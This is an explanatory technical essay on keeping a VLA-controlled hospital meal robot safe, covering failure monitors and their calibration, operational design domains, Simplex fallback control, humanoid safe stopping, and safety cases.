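Suppose our robot is lowering the tray onto the bedside table when its grip begins to slip. Each time the VLA produces a new stretch of movement, the monitor reads a signal, such as the network's internal activity, and converts it into a numerical score that should rise as failure becomes more likely. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot has until the tray falls to respond.

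Podolinsky and colleagues define two times to help judge an alarm. The detection time is when the score first reaches the threshold. The failure time is when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck badly enough that someone should step in.

### Signals and scores

One possible sign of failure is disagreement among several movements that the VLA generates from the same image. Measuring how far apart the movements are would be misleading, because there may be two good ways round a drip stand. FIPER, the monitor presented in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore sorts the movements into bins and measures their entropy. If five of ten movements go left and five go right, they fill two bins and the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten fall into different bins, the entropy is about 3.3 bits, a sign that the VLA has no clear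 solution.

FIPER also measures how unfamiliar the input is. Two small networks receive the VLA's encoding of the camera image. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy the first network's output on images from successful runs. The copy becomes poor when an image is unlike those, so the difference between the two outputs can serve as a score for unfamiliarity.

Other monitors use the VLA's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to turn an image into a movement. SAFE feeds these activations to a small network trained on successful and failed runs.

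Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the activations to measure progress. They label each moment t of a successful run of length T with the share of the run that remains,

remaining = 1 − t/T

and fit a linear formula that predicts this share from the activations. The score is the predicted share minus the share that should remain by then, given the average length of successful runs. If placing the tray usually takes 20 seconds, half should remain after 10. If the formula predicts that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. But a robot that waits for the patient to move her arm also falls behind schedule, so this score can rise when the robot is behaving well.

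Finally, a second model can evaluate the video. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from ten camera frames at a time. It doesn't use the VLA's activations, so it may detect errors that those activations don't reflect.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all five signals on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

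| Signal | Monitor | AUROC, tasks used in training | AUROC, new tasks | Time to score (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | FIPER's entropy score | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar input | FIPER's novelty score | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Internal activations | SAFE | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Measured progress | Progress Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Second model's judgement | Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.92 | – | 550 |

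The novelty score dropped most on new tasks, as expected, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot does it correctly. A robot that takes open-ended instructions will often be given new tasks.

The 1.1 milliseconds for the entropy score almost certainly exclude the time to generate the extra samples. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) included that time and measured 225 milliseconds for FIPER, compared with 67 for the VLA alone.

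### SAFE and FIPER

Most earlier monitors needed separate training for each task. *SAFE* showed in 2025 that one monitor could cover many tasks, because a vision-language-action model's activations tend to move into the same region when it fails. In one run, the activations entered this region after the robot dropped a pot.

The simulated tests used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates movements as tokens) on ten long LIBERO tasks, and a reproduction of π0 on eight other tasks with two kinds of robot. On tasks kept out of training, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Methods that used the VLA's own confidence in its output reached 0.54 to 0.62, which supports the earlier point that a model's own uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to its errors.

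On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. A version of SAFE again did best, although a simple distance measure did almost as well. In the two failed real runs the paper illustrates, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

FIPER raises an alarm only if its novelty and entropy scores are both high over several recent steps. Römer and colleagues require both because a VLA can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and because successful runs also contain moments of uncertainty. FIPER needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage in a hospital, where collecting them could injure patients. The researchers found that it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

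Other teams got mixed results with FIPER. Liu and colleagues tested it on recordings of a real robot running π0.5. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.76 for stacking plates, but 0.51 for folding cloth, about the same as guessing. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, which reduces false alarms but misses any failure where either score stays low. For example, if the VLA consistently generates the same wrong movement, the entropy is low and FIPER raises no alarm.

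### Early alarms and accurate alarms

An AUROC for a whole run can hide a late alarm because it uses the monitor's highest score at any point in the run. A score that rises only after the robot has dropped a tray counts as much as one that rises beforehand.

Part of the problem is that SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the opening seconds when the robot is still working normally. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026, not the Ma and colleagues cited above) argue that this makes alarms come too early or too late. They marked by hand when each failure began. Because this is laborious, they first train their monitor on rough signs of trouble, such as successive movements that contradict each other or an arm that barely moves. They then train it on a small number of marked runs, chosen where it is least certain.

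FailureSpot was tested moment by moment on seven simulated tasks that it had not trained on. Its AUROC with π0 was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE, and with π0-FAST it was 0.86, compared with 0.82. It did not improve on SAFE with OpenVLA. At the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average failure, but some alarms could still have been far too early and others too late without changing the averages much.

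Podolinsky and colleagues counted how many failures each monitor caught by the time the failure happened. Their own monitor, VLA-TuG, also uses activations, but it trains only on the part of a failed run before the failure. On simulated skills absent from training, it caught 39% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. SAFE caught 30%, and FailureSpot, which they had to recreate from its description because its code wasn't public, caught 20%. On a real Kinova arm, VLA-TuG caught 26% and SAFE 25%.

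The Progress Probe was often late too. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught none of the simulated failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. One version of SAFE, which unlike the probe was trained on failures, had caught more at each of these points, including 72% by the end.

The probe's results on a real arm varied a lot between tasks. Its moment-by-moment AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and the same movement may spill them one time and not the next. Oddly, the figure for beans was 0.84 when the probe had not trained on that task. Each task had only 20 test runs, probably too few to rely on. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 over the six tasks, the highest of all the monitors, but the six separate figures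 average 0.72, which is lower than the 0.76 that the same calculation gives for one of the unfamiliarity monitors.

ReAP tries to gain time by predicting failures as well as detecting them. Its detector scores the current camera image. Its predictor takes the movement the VLA proposes, forecasts how the detector would represent the scene afterwards, and scores that forecast before the arm moves. Either score can raise the alarm. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed movement with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so the forecast does depend on the proposed movement.

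They compared monitors on the ten long LIBERO tasks, using false-alarm targets between 5% and 25%. Their published scores combine false alarms with missed failures, but simple arithmetic separates the two, and the table gives the results as approximate percentages. The last column shows how far into a failed run the first alarm came on average, counting a missed failure as 100%.

| VLA | Monitor | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures missed | Time of first alarm |
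|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 93 | 1 | 16 |
| π0 | FIPER | 12 | 15 | 52 |
| π0 | SAFE | 11 | 16 | 38 |
| π0 | ReAP | 5 | 23 | 40 |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 7 | 31 | 81 |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 12 | 51 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 27 | 19 | 33 |

Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty in how the VLA generates its movements, seems to give the earliest warnings. But it raises an alarm in nearly every run, so an alarm is little evidence that a run is failing. With OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy in the full comparison, but its alarms came very late. ReAP's alarms came much earlier, but it raised false alarms in more than a quarter of successful runs. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.90. The robot kept going after alarms in those tests, so they don't show whether stopping it would have prevented anything.

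### False alarms and missed failures

SAFE, FIPER, FailureSpot, the Progress Probe and ReAP all set their thresholds using only successful runs, mostly by conformal prediction. A 5% threshold then means that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, provided new runs resemble the old ones. It doesn't limit missed failures, because no failed runs were used to set it. Some of these monitors learn from failures during training, which can improve the score but adds no guarantee.

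A monitor can meet the 5% limit on false alarms and still miss most failures. For example, a monitor that ignores the robot and raises an alarm at random in one run out of 20 meets the limit exactly but misses 95% of failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the limit.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how often the robot fails, so a 5% false-alarm limit doesn't make each alarm 95% likely to be right. *SAFE* describes a score above the threshold as grounds for declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm limit, which could easily be mistaken for the chance that the robot is failing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deliveries fail and the monitor performs as the Progress Probe did in simulation, catching 64% of failures and raising false alarms on 5% of successful deliveries. It would raise about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones,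 so only about one alarm in nine would be real, and nurses might soon ignore them.

VLA-TuG is the only one of these monitors that bounds both false alarms and missed failures. Its calibration also uses failed runs, each labelled with its failure time. The software tests whether each possible threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen limit and triggers an alarm by the failure time in at least a chosen share of failures. It accepts only thresholds that pass both tests with 90% confidence overall. If none passes, it selects no threshold, so the engineers learn before deployment that the monitor can't meet the requirements.

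The drawback is that this approach requires recorded failures. In simulation, each calibration set contained 92 to 120 failed runs. The real-robot sets had only 12 to 14 successful runs, too few to certify useful limits on both errors.

VLA-TuG's limit on false alarms held in up to 86% of certified runs on new tasks, against at most 21% for the baselines. Each of the 14 runs was a complete cycle of training, calibrating and testing the monitor on a particular division of the simulated tasks, not a single attempt at a task by a robot. The baselines set the threshold for the same VLA-TuG score in other ways, so the comparison tests calibration methods and provides little evidence about rival monitors.

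The table shows one of the two settings that produced the 86%, with a false-alarm limit of 15%. Max-conformal calibration uses a constant threshold, while functional conformal calibration lets the threshold vary over time. The last two columns are averages on the new tasks.

| Calibration | Cycles with a threshold | Limit held on new tasks | False alarms (%) | Failures caught in time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
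| VLA-TuG's | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 9.8 | 27.1 |
| Max-conformal | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 25.8 | 50.7 |
| Functional conformal | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

The 86% is therefore six out of seven cycles, since VLA-TuG abstained on the other seven. The baselines never abstain, so their percentages cover all 14. If abstentions counted as failures to provide a valid bound, VLA-TuG's figure would be 43%, still the highest. The "at most 21%" also holds only for max-conformal calibration with limits of 15% and above, because functional conformal calibration reached 29% here.

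The bound on missed failures was very weak. It required VLA-TuG to catch at least 15% of failures in time, and VLA-TuG met this requirement in five of the seven cycles. VLA-TuG's threshold reduced false alarms partly by triggering fewer alarms overall, and it caught about half as many failures in time as the max-conformal threshold.

Having both bounds makes it possible to guarantee a minimum share of alarms that are real. In the simulations, that minimum is 58–71%, depending on the limits chosen, but more than half of the simulated runs were failures. The 71% figure comes from allowing false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs and catching at least 35% of failures in time. If only 1% of deliveries fail, the same limits guarantee a minimum of just 1.7%.

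### The time budget of an alarm

Suppose the arm is moving the tray at 0.3 m/s when it starts to drift towards the patient's hand, 30 cm away. Without an alarm, the tray reaches the hand after 1 second. The alarm is certain to prevent this if

detection delay + computing time + braking time < time to contact

The detection delay is the time until the score reaches the threshold, excluding computing time. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulations, the VLA produced a new stretch of movement every 0.4 seconds, so the arm could drift for that long before the monitor had new activations to read. The computing times below come from Liu and colleagues for the first two rows and from Bhardwaj and colleagues for the video model, and were measured on different processors. Braking at 1 m/s², gently enough to keep the soup in the bowl, takes 0.3 seconds.

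| Monitor | Detection delay (s) | Computing (s) | Braking (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Sampled movements | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Second model watching video | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

The video model is too slow here. The sum slightly overestimates the stopping distance, because the arm covers less ground as it slows down, but with this monitor the tray would still need 33 cm to stop.

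The other two are in time only if one reading is enough. If the score doesn't reach the threshold until a second reading, each total rises by 0.4 seconds, and even the activation monitor takes 1.17 seconds. FIPER adds up its scores over several steps, so it could easily need more than one reading.

The hospital could have the VLA update its movements more often, as it did on the real arm in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, every 0.12 seconds. Slowing the arm down would help more. At 0.15 m/s, the tray takes 2 seconds to reach the hand and 0.15 seconds to stop, so all three monitors would be in time even with a second reading.

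A forecast can also cut the detection delay to zero, if ReAP's predictor flags the drifting movement before the arm carries it out. Computing then takes about 0.08 seconds, and the arm can stop in less than 0.4 seconds in total.

An alarm raised after the tray has burned the patient's hand may be accurate, but it comes too late to prevent that injury. It might still prevent a second accident, such as the robot driving through the spilled soup. Even the stricter test of catching a failure "in time" counts an alarm at the exact moment of failure as a success, even though there may be no time left to brake. With the activation monitor, computing and braking take 0.37 seconds, so the score has to cross the threshold at least that long before contact. A hospital would need to know how many dangerous failures the monitor catches that early, which is a harder test than accuracy over a whole run.

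Some harmful deliveries may never trigger an alarm. If the patient in room 7 must not eat, the VLA can still put the tray down smoothly and on schedule. The samples agree, the scene is familiar and the activations resemble those of a successful delivery, because the VLA has followed the planner's instructions exactly.

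## Restricted operating domains and fallback behaviour

A monitor that tracks the VLA won't detect that the patient in room 7 must not eat. The hospital can still prevent the robot from delivering food there by keeping it out of the rooms of patients who are fasting or have severe allergies. The robot can then follow a list of rooms that the nurses keep up to date instead of judging what each patient can eat.

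That list would be part of an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions and tasks for which the hospital approves the robot. The idea comes from automated driving. The definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A carmaker might approve a system only for motorways in daylight. Engineers can state these boundaries and collect evidence that the system works inside them without listing every driving situation, which would be impossible.

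Railway engineers also use restricted operating domains. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an application that uses pictures of a component. Experts set limits on the picture's brightness and on the component's rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement (5 millimetres). Such limits are useful because software can check each picture against them and reject any that falls outside.

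### A domain for the meal robot

The hospital's version might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Limit | How the robot could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Pantry, corridor and rooms 1–12, except rooms on the nurses' exclusion list | Position on its map, and the list |
| Lighting | At least 100 lux | Light sensor |
| Crowding | At most three people within 5 m | Laser scanner and a learned person detector |
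| Speed | At most 0.5 m/s with a hot tray | Wheel sensors |
| Load | One covered tray of up to 3 kg | Weight sensor in the arm, and a camera for the cover |
| Tasks | Take a meal to a bedside table, or bring back an empty tray | Comparison with a fixed list |
| Objects | Hospital trays with a barcode | Barcode reader |

Some of these checks are much more reliable than others. Simple sensors measure light, weight and speed, but counting people requires a learned detector, which may miss somebody behind a curtain.

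The robot has no sensor for some equally important conditions, such as "no confused patient nearby". A patient with delirium may grab the tray or step in front of the robot, and may look like any other patient until she does. Nurses can put her room on the exclusion list, but she can still walk into the corridor. The hospital therefore has to treat this condition as an assumption, make somebody responsible for it, and consider what happens when it is false. A covered tray moving at 0.5 m/s is less dangerous to her than an open bowl of soup moving at 1 m/s.

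### What the limits save and what they cost

The earlier list of possible hazards had 1.2 million combinations of actions and objects, which would take someone about 139 days to judge. If the domain permits 4 actions, 6 kinds of object and 5 surfaces, there are 120 combinations, which would take 20 minutes at the same rate. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, the speed limit also shortens the robot's stopping distance from 0.72 m at 1 m/s to 0.24 m at 0.5 m/s.

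Restricting the operating domain means the robot turns down work. If each of the seven conditions in the table holds for 90% of the deliveries nurses want, and the conditions are independent, all seven hold for only 48% of those deliveries. Real conditions can fail together, so the robot may turn down fewer deliveries than this, but it would probably be unavailable when the ward is busiest and nurses most want help.

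A robot can sometimes complete part of a job instead of abandoning all of it. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software cancels that visit and keeps the other two. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only at reduced speed. Their operating domain also covers privacy requirements and who may give the robot orders. A separate set of limits specifies which actions the robot may take and how long it may work before a checkpoint.

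### Limiting tasks and meanings

An automated car only has to drive, so its operational design domain (ODD) mostly describes its surroundings. Our robot takes its task from a written or spoken instruction, and the same room can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of general multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, without an ODD, because the models have too many applications. It proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

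A list of permitted tasks still isn't enough if its wording is ambiguous. "Help the patient with her lunch" could mean bringing the tray, cutting up the food or feeding her. "Put it where she can reach it" could mean the table or her lap.

The hospital could limit what an instruction can mean by allowing only a small set of forms, such as "take tray [barcode] to the bedside table in room [number]". The language model would only choose a form and fill in the blanks. The robot would read the result back to the nurse, and an ordinary program would reject anything that didn't fit. Relying on the planner to reject bad instructions would be risky, since Lin and colleagues found that adding everyday objects to a photograph could reverse a fifth of a planner's refusals.

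The language model can still fill in a blank wrongly. If it writes 11 instead of 7 and the nurse doesn't notice, the robot makes a permitted delivery to the wrong patient. The forms limit which mistakes are possible but give no bound on how often they happen.

### Narrow domains and general robots

Narrow domains are practical because a hospital can start using a robot before anyone has worked out how to assure it for every task. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* says that presuming evaluators must first deal with every conceivable task is unproductive and contrary to established safety practice. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a related trade-off between how much guardrails cover and how strongly they enforce it. Their work is mostly about conversation, but the same trade-off applies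 to a robot that handles meal trays.

The argument against narrow domains is that they remove the reason for buying a general robot. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use learned models because they can't fully specify the domain. If the hospital can specify every tray, route and table, a conventional cart on a fixed route may do the job for less money, with far less to verify. The nurses might have wanted a robot that could also fetch a blanket or pick up a dropped phone. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a safety layer certifies a robot by blocking everything it tries to do, but their framework has no theory of how much usefulness to give up.

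This objection is strongest against a domain that fixes everything. The hospital can fix the task and the rooms but leave open how the tray lies on the counter and how the arm gets round a drip stand. A VLA is most useful for that kind of variation. The hospital can also approve several narrow tasks for one machine, one at a time, but then the combinations need checking too. A robot that may carry trays and move furniture could push a bedside table into the doorway and be unable to leave.

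### Detecting the edge of the domain

The limits only help if the robot detects that it has crossed one. For conditions that simple sensors can measure, a program compares each reading with the table. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* warns that such limits don't always match the range of data on which a network works well. When staff put up Christmas decorations in the ward, every condition in the table still holds, but the camera images may look unlike anything in the VLA's training. So the robot also needs a check on the images, such as FIPER's novelty score.

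*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models to perceive domain conditions. These models might recognise a wet-floor sign or a crowded corridor without special training. But, like any second learned model, they may fail in the same unfamiliar scene as the model controlling the robot.

Software can predict some exits from the operating domain. If visiting hours start at 14:00 and a delivery takes five minutes, the robot shouldn't set out at 13:57. The software can't predict a power cut that darkens the corridor or a family coming round the corner, so for these cases the robot needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour that is still safe outside the domain.

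### Simplex and the recoverability condition

Simplex is a standard engineering arrangement for switching to a fallback. It was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In our robot, the planner and VLA would be the capable controller, and the safe controller might be a short conventional program that brakes and holds the tray level.

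The simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the robot's task, such as delivering lunch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, because it lets a powerful model contribute without making every safety claim depend on the model being right. Simplex switches control from the VLA to the simple controller, whereas a safety filter adjusts the VLA's commands but leaves it in control.

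The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still cope. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states, *R*, are the admissible states with this property:

if the simple controller takes over in *R*, every later state is also in *R*

Suppose the monitor checks the robot every Δ seconds. It may leave the VLA in control only if

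Reach(s, any command, Δ) ⊆ R

Reach is the set of states the robot can reach from its current state *s* by the next check. If all of these states are recoverable, the robot will still be recoverable at the next check. If not, the monitor switches now. A robot that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses reachable sets like this to decide when to switch.

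For example, suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a glass door, it can brake at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds. The simple controller needs 0.5 m to stop, so at 0.6 m from the door it can still stop the robot in time. But if the VLA accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next check, the robot will be 0.38 m from the door, moving at 1.2 m/s, and will need 0.72 m to stop. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller if the distance is less than 0.94 m. If the motors can't drive the robot faster than 1 m/s, 0.7 m is enough, so a speed limit also lets the VLA stay in control for longer.

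*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) emphasises the importance of describing *R* correctly. A robot that can brake at only 0.8 m/s² on a wet floor needs 0.63 m to stop from 1 m/s. A monitor designed for dry floors will switch to the fallback too late on a wet one, and a monitor that assumes every floor is wet will switch too often.

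The system also needs a rule for returning control to the VLA. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor waits until the simple controller has stabilised the system before switching back. A robot following this rule could still alternate forever, with the VLA driving up to an obstacle and the fallback backing away from it. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting* (2026) requires the robot to make up any ground lost under the learned controller before that controller regains control. Under stated conditions, this guarantees that the switching ends and the robot reaches its goal. The researchers tested the method on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground.

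Simplex still requires verification, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that puts most of that burden on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic. If the camera gives the monitor a wrong distance, the safety proof no longer applies. Simplex also works only for hazards that the system can measure and recover from, so it cannot help once a fasting patient has eaten a meal.

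### When stopping is not safe

Simplex guarantees only that a robot stays within the states its engineers have defined as admissible. If they rule out only collisions, a robot that stops in the doorway of a patient's room with a tray of hot soup counts as safe indefinitely. Yet an emergency team can't reach the patient, someone may try to lift the soup off the robot's arm, and its battery is running down.

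If the engineers add "not standing in a doorway" to the requirements, braking is no longer an adequate fallback. The simple controller has to drive the robot out, and the monitor must not let the robot enter the doorway unless the way back is clear. A robot that needs 1.5 m to clear the doorway and reverses at 0.3 m/s still blocks it for up to five seconds. Reversing also requires a map and a rear-facing scanner, which make the controller more complex and which the engineers have to verify. It might be easier to change the hardware so that the robot carries the meal in a closed compartment.

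Our robot has wheels, which makes it easier to stop safely than a walking robot. A statically stable robot stays upright when the power goes off, while a dynamically stable one has to keep balancing and may fall, according to remarks by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, reported by ZDNet Korea. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. On an ordinary machine, an emergency stop opens switches that cut the power. In a Siemens reference design, the estimated dangerous failure rate of those switches is about 1.5 per billion hours. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make it fall. Its safe state is a balanced stance, which lasts only as long as the balancing software works, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

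Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved one-inch cubes in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone breaks a light beam on the open side, a safety computer sends the robot a stop command. The stop itself takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. A robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

They estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, more than the width of the cell. With the longest wireless delay they list, this rises to about 1.3 seconds and 2 metres. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials in which they cut the wireless connection. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

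The set of states from which a humanoid can recover is too complicated to calculate exactly, so researchers estimate it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the states from which a fixed fallback has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. The researchers simulate many stops, concentrating on states near the envelope's boundary, and train a network to predict whether a stop will succeed. If the predicted probability of success drops below the chosen level, the monitor triggers the fallback while it is still likely to work.

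*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a second fallback for when it is too late to stop upright, in which the robot damps its joints and falls. The robot attempts an upright stop only if two learned estimates have both been favourable over several recent readings.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. It did worse at higher speeds and could recover only up to about 2–3 m/s. The decision rule approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures describe the same starting states, the rule approved only about 65% of the stops that would have succeeded. The robot would then have fallen unnecessarily in the other 35% or so, which may be reasonable in an empty laboratory but not beside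 a hospital bed.

This arrangement resembles Simplex but lacks its proof, because both the fallback and the estimate of when the fallback works are learned. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about Sun and colleagues' monitor.

### Limits of robots now in use

Agility Robotics' Digit, a warehouse humanoid, has been in commercial use since 2024. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) reports that Digit robots have worked over 65,000 hours in North American warehouses and factories. Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes its ability to work close to people as a milestone for the industry.

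According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Agility says Digit 5 is the first Digit it engineered to share a floor with people at scale. The robot weighs 129 kg, so a fall could seriously injure someone. When a person comes near, it can move around them, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. Sitting down is a sensible fallback for a humanoid because it leaves the robot less far to fall. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts these graded responses with a robot that shuts off and needs a restart. He adds that a cage isn't practical in aisles where people work.

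The stated domain is still narrow. Agility offers the robot for manufacturing, warehouses and distribution, with repeated lifts of up to 22.7 kg. Early access is due in the first half of 2027. The 65,000 hours are good evidence about moving boxes but much weaker evidence about what happens when a person steps into the robot's path, because earlier models weren't designed to share floors with people.

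1X's NEO, a humanoid for the home, has limits on tasks and rooms. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first customers' robots will do only basic tasks alone, with cooking blocked at first. Owners can mark rooms as forbidden, but then the robot can't clean them. For an unfamiliar task, an employee guides the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle any task longer than 30 seconds alone.

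The remote employee extends what NEO can do but isn't an emergency fallback, because the owner has to schedule the session and give the employee access. Human control also doesn't remove the physical hazards. In an early press trial, a person controlled NEO throughout, and it still nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

A home is also difficult to describe as a domain. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the company iMerit lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Banning a robot from cooking or entering the bedroom limits none of these.

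### Widening a domain on evidence

1X expects NEO to learn from its remote sessions and take on more tasks. But training on a task doesn't show that the robot can do it safely, so a hospital should ask for separate evidence before relaxing a limit.

Suppose a hospital wants its meal robot to work during visiting hours. A porter could walk beside the robot with a stop button and record every failure, counting any delivery in which the porter has to step in, even if nobody is hurt. By the 3/n rule, 300 representative deliveries without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate in visiting hours at about 1%. The hospital can then decide whether that is low enough to send the robot out alone.

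Relaxing limits one at a time can leave combinations of conditions untested. A robot that has passed tests in a crowded corridor and in a dim one has not been shown to work in a corridor that is both crowded and dim. Experts usually define operating domains by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the boundary from recorded data. Such a boundary could exclude dim, crowded corridors until the data includes some, even if the light level and the number of people are each within their limits.

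The domain has to shrink again if the developer updates the model, because the earlier runs no longer count. The porter would have to go back to walking beside the robot during visiting hours until the new version had completed its own 300 deliveries.

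## Safety cases, standards and the combination of methods

A porter who walks beside the robot for 300 deliveries collects evidence, but somebody at the hospital still has to decide whether it is enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. It is a structured argument, with its evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe in a stated use. It links four kinds of statement, shown here for one hazard:

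- **Claim:** the robot never serves food to a patient who must fast.
- **Argument:** the robot enters only rooms that the nurses allow, and it releases the tray only after it has matched the patient's wristband to a diet record that permits a meal.
- **Evidence:** tests of the barcode reader, audits of the nurses' list, and a model checker's result that no accepted plan releases the tray before a match.
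- **Assumptions:** patients wear their own wristbands, and the diet records are up to date.

Writing this down can expose a weakness. If the nurses compile their list from the diet records, both protections depend on the same records. If a doctor gives an order at 11:50 for a patient to fast and nobody enters it until 12:30, the robot passes both checks at 12:05 and serves the meal.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, often in Goal Structuring Notation. They split the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or a record to support it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, whose test of validity requires every claim to have evidence based on objective data. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt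 a claim or its evidence, such as "the wristband reader fails on wet wristbands".

### A safety case for the meal robot

A hospital could assign the main hazards like this:

| Hazard | Main protection | Evidence | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into somebody | Motion filter with a laser scanner | Proof of the stopping distance, and brake tests | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
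| It drives into a shut door | Plan check, and a last look at the door | Model checker's result | The camera software recognises a shut door |
| A fasting patient gets a meal | Exclusion list and wristband check | Reader tests and audits | The diet record is current |
| The tray goes on the wrong table | Threshold for asking a nurse | Past requests with the right answer marked | New requests resemble the old ones |
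| The arm spills the soup | Covered tray, slow arm and failure monitor | Recorded failures that the monitor caught in time | The grip slips slowly enough for the arm to stop |
| The robot stops in a doorway | Fallback that drives it clear | Tests of the fallback | The way back stays free |
| The scene is unlike the VLA's training | Operating limits and a novelty score | Supervised deliveries within the limits | The score rises in the scenes that matter |

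The first row has a proof that holds under stated assumptions, the fourth an error rate averaged over many requests, and the fifth a count of past failures. Nobody can add up such different kinds of evidence into one meaningful figure for "acceptably safe". The hospital also needs a separate target for each row, because a tray left on the wrong table does far less harm than a meal delivered to a fasting patient.

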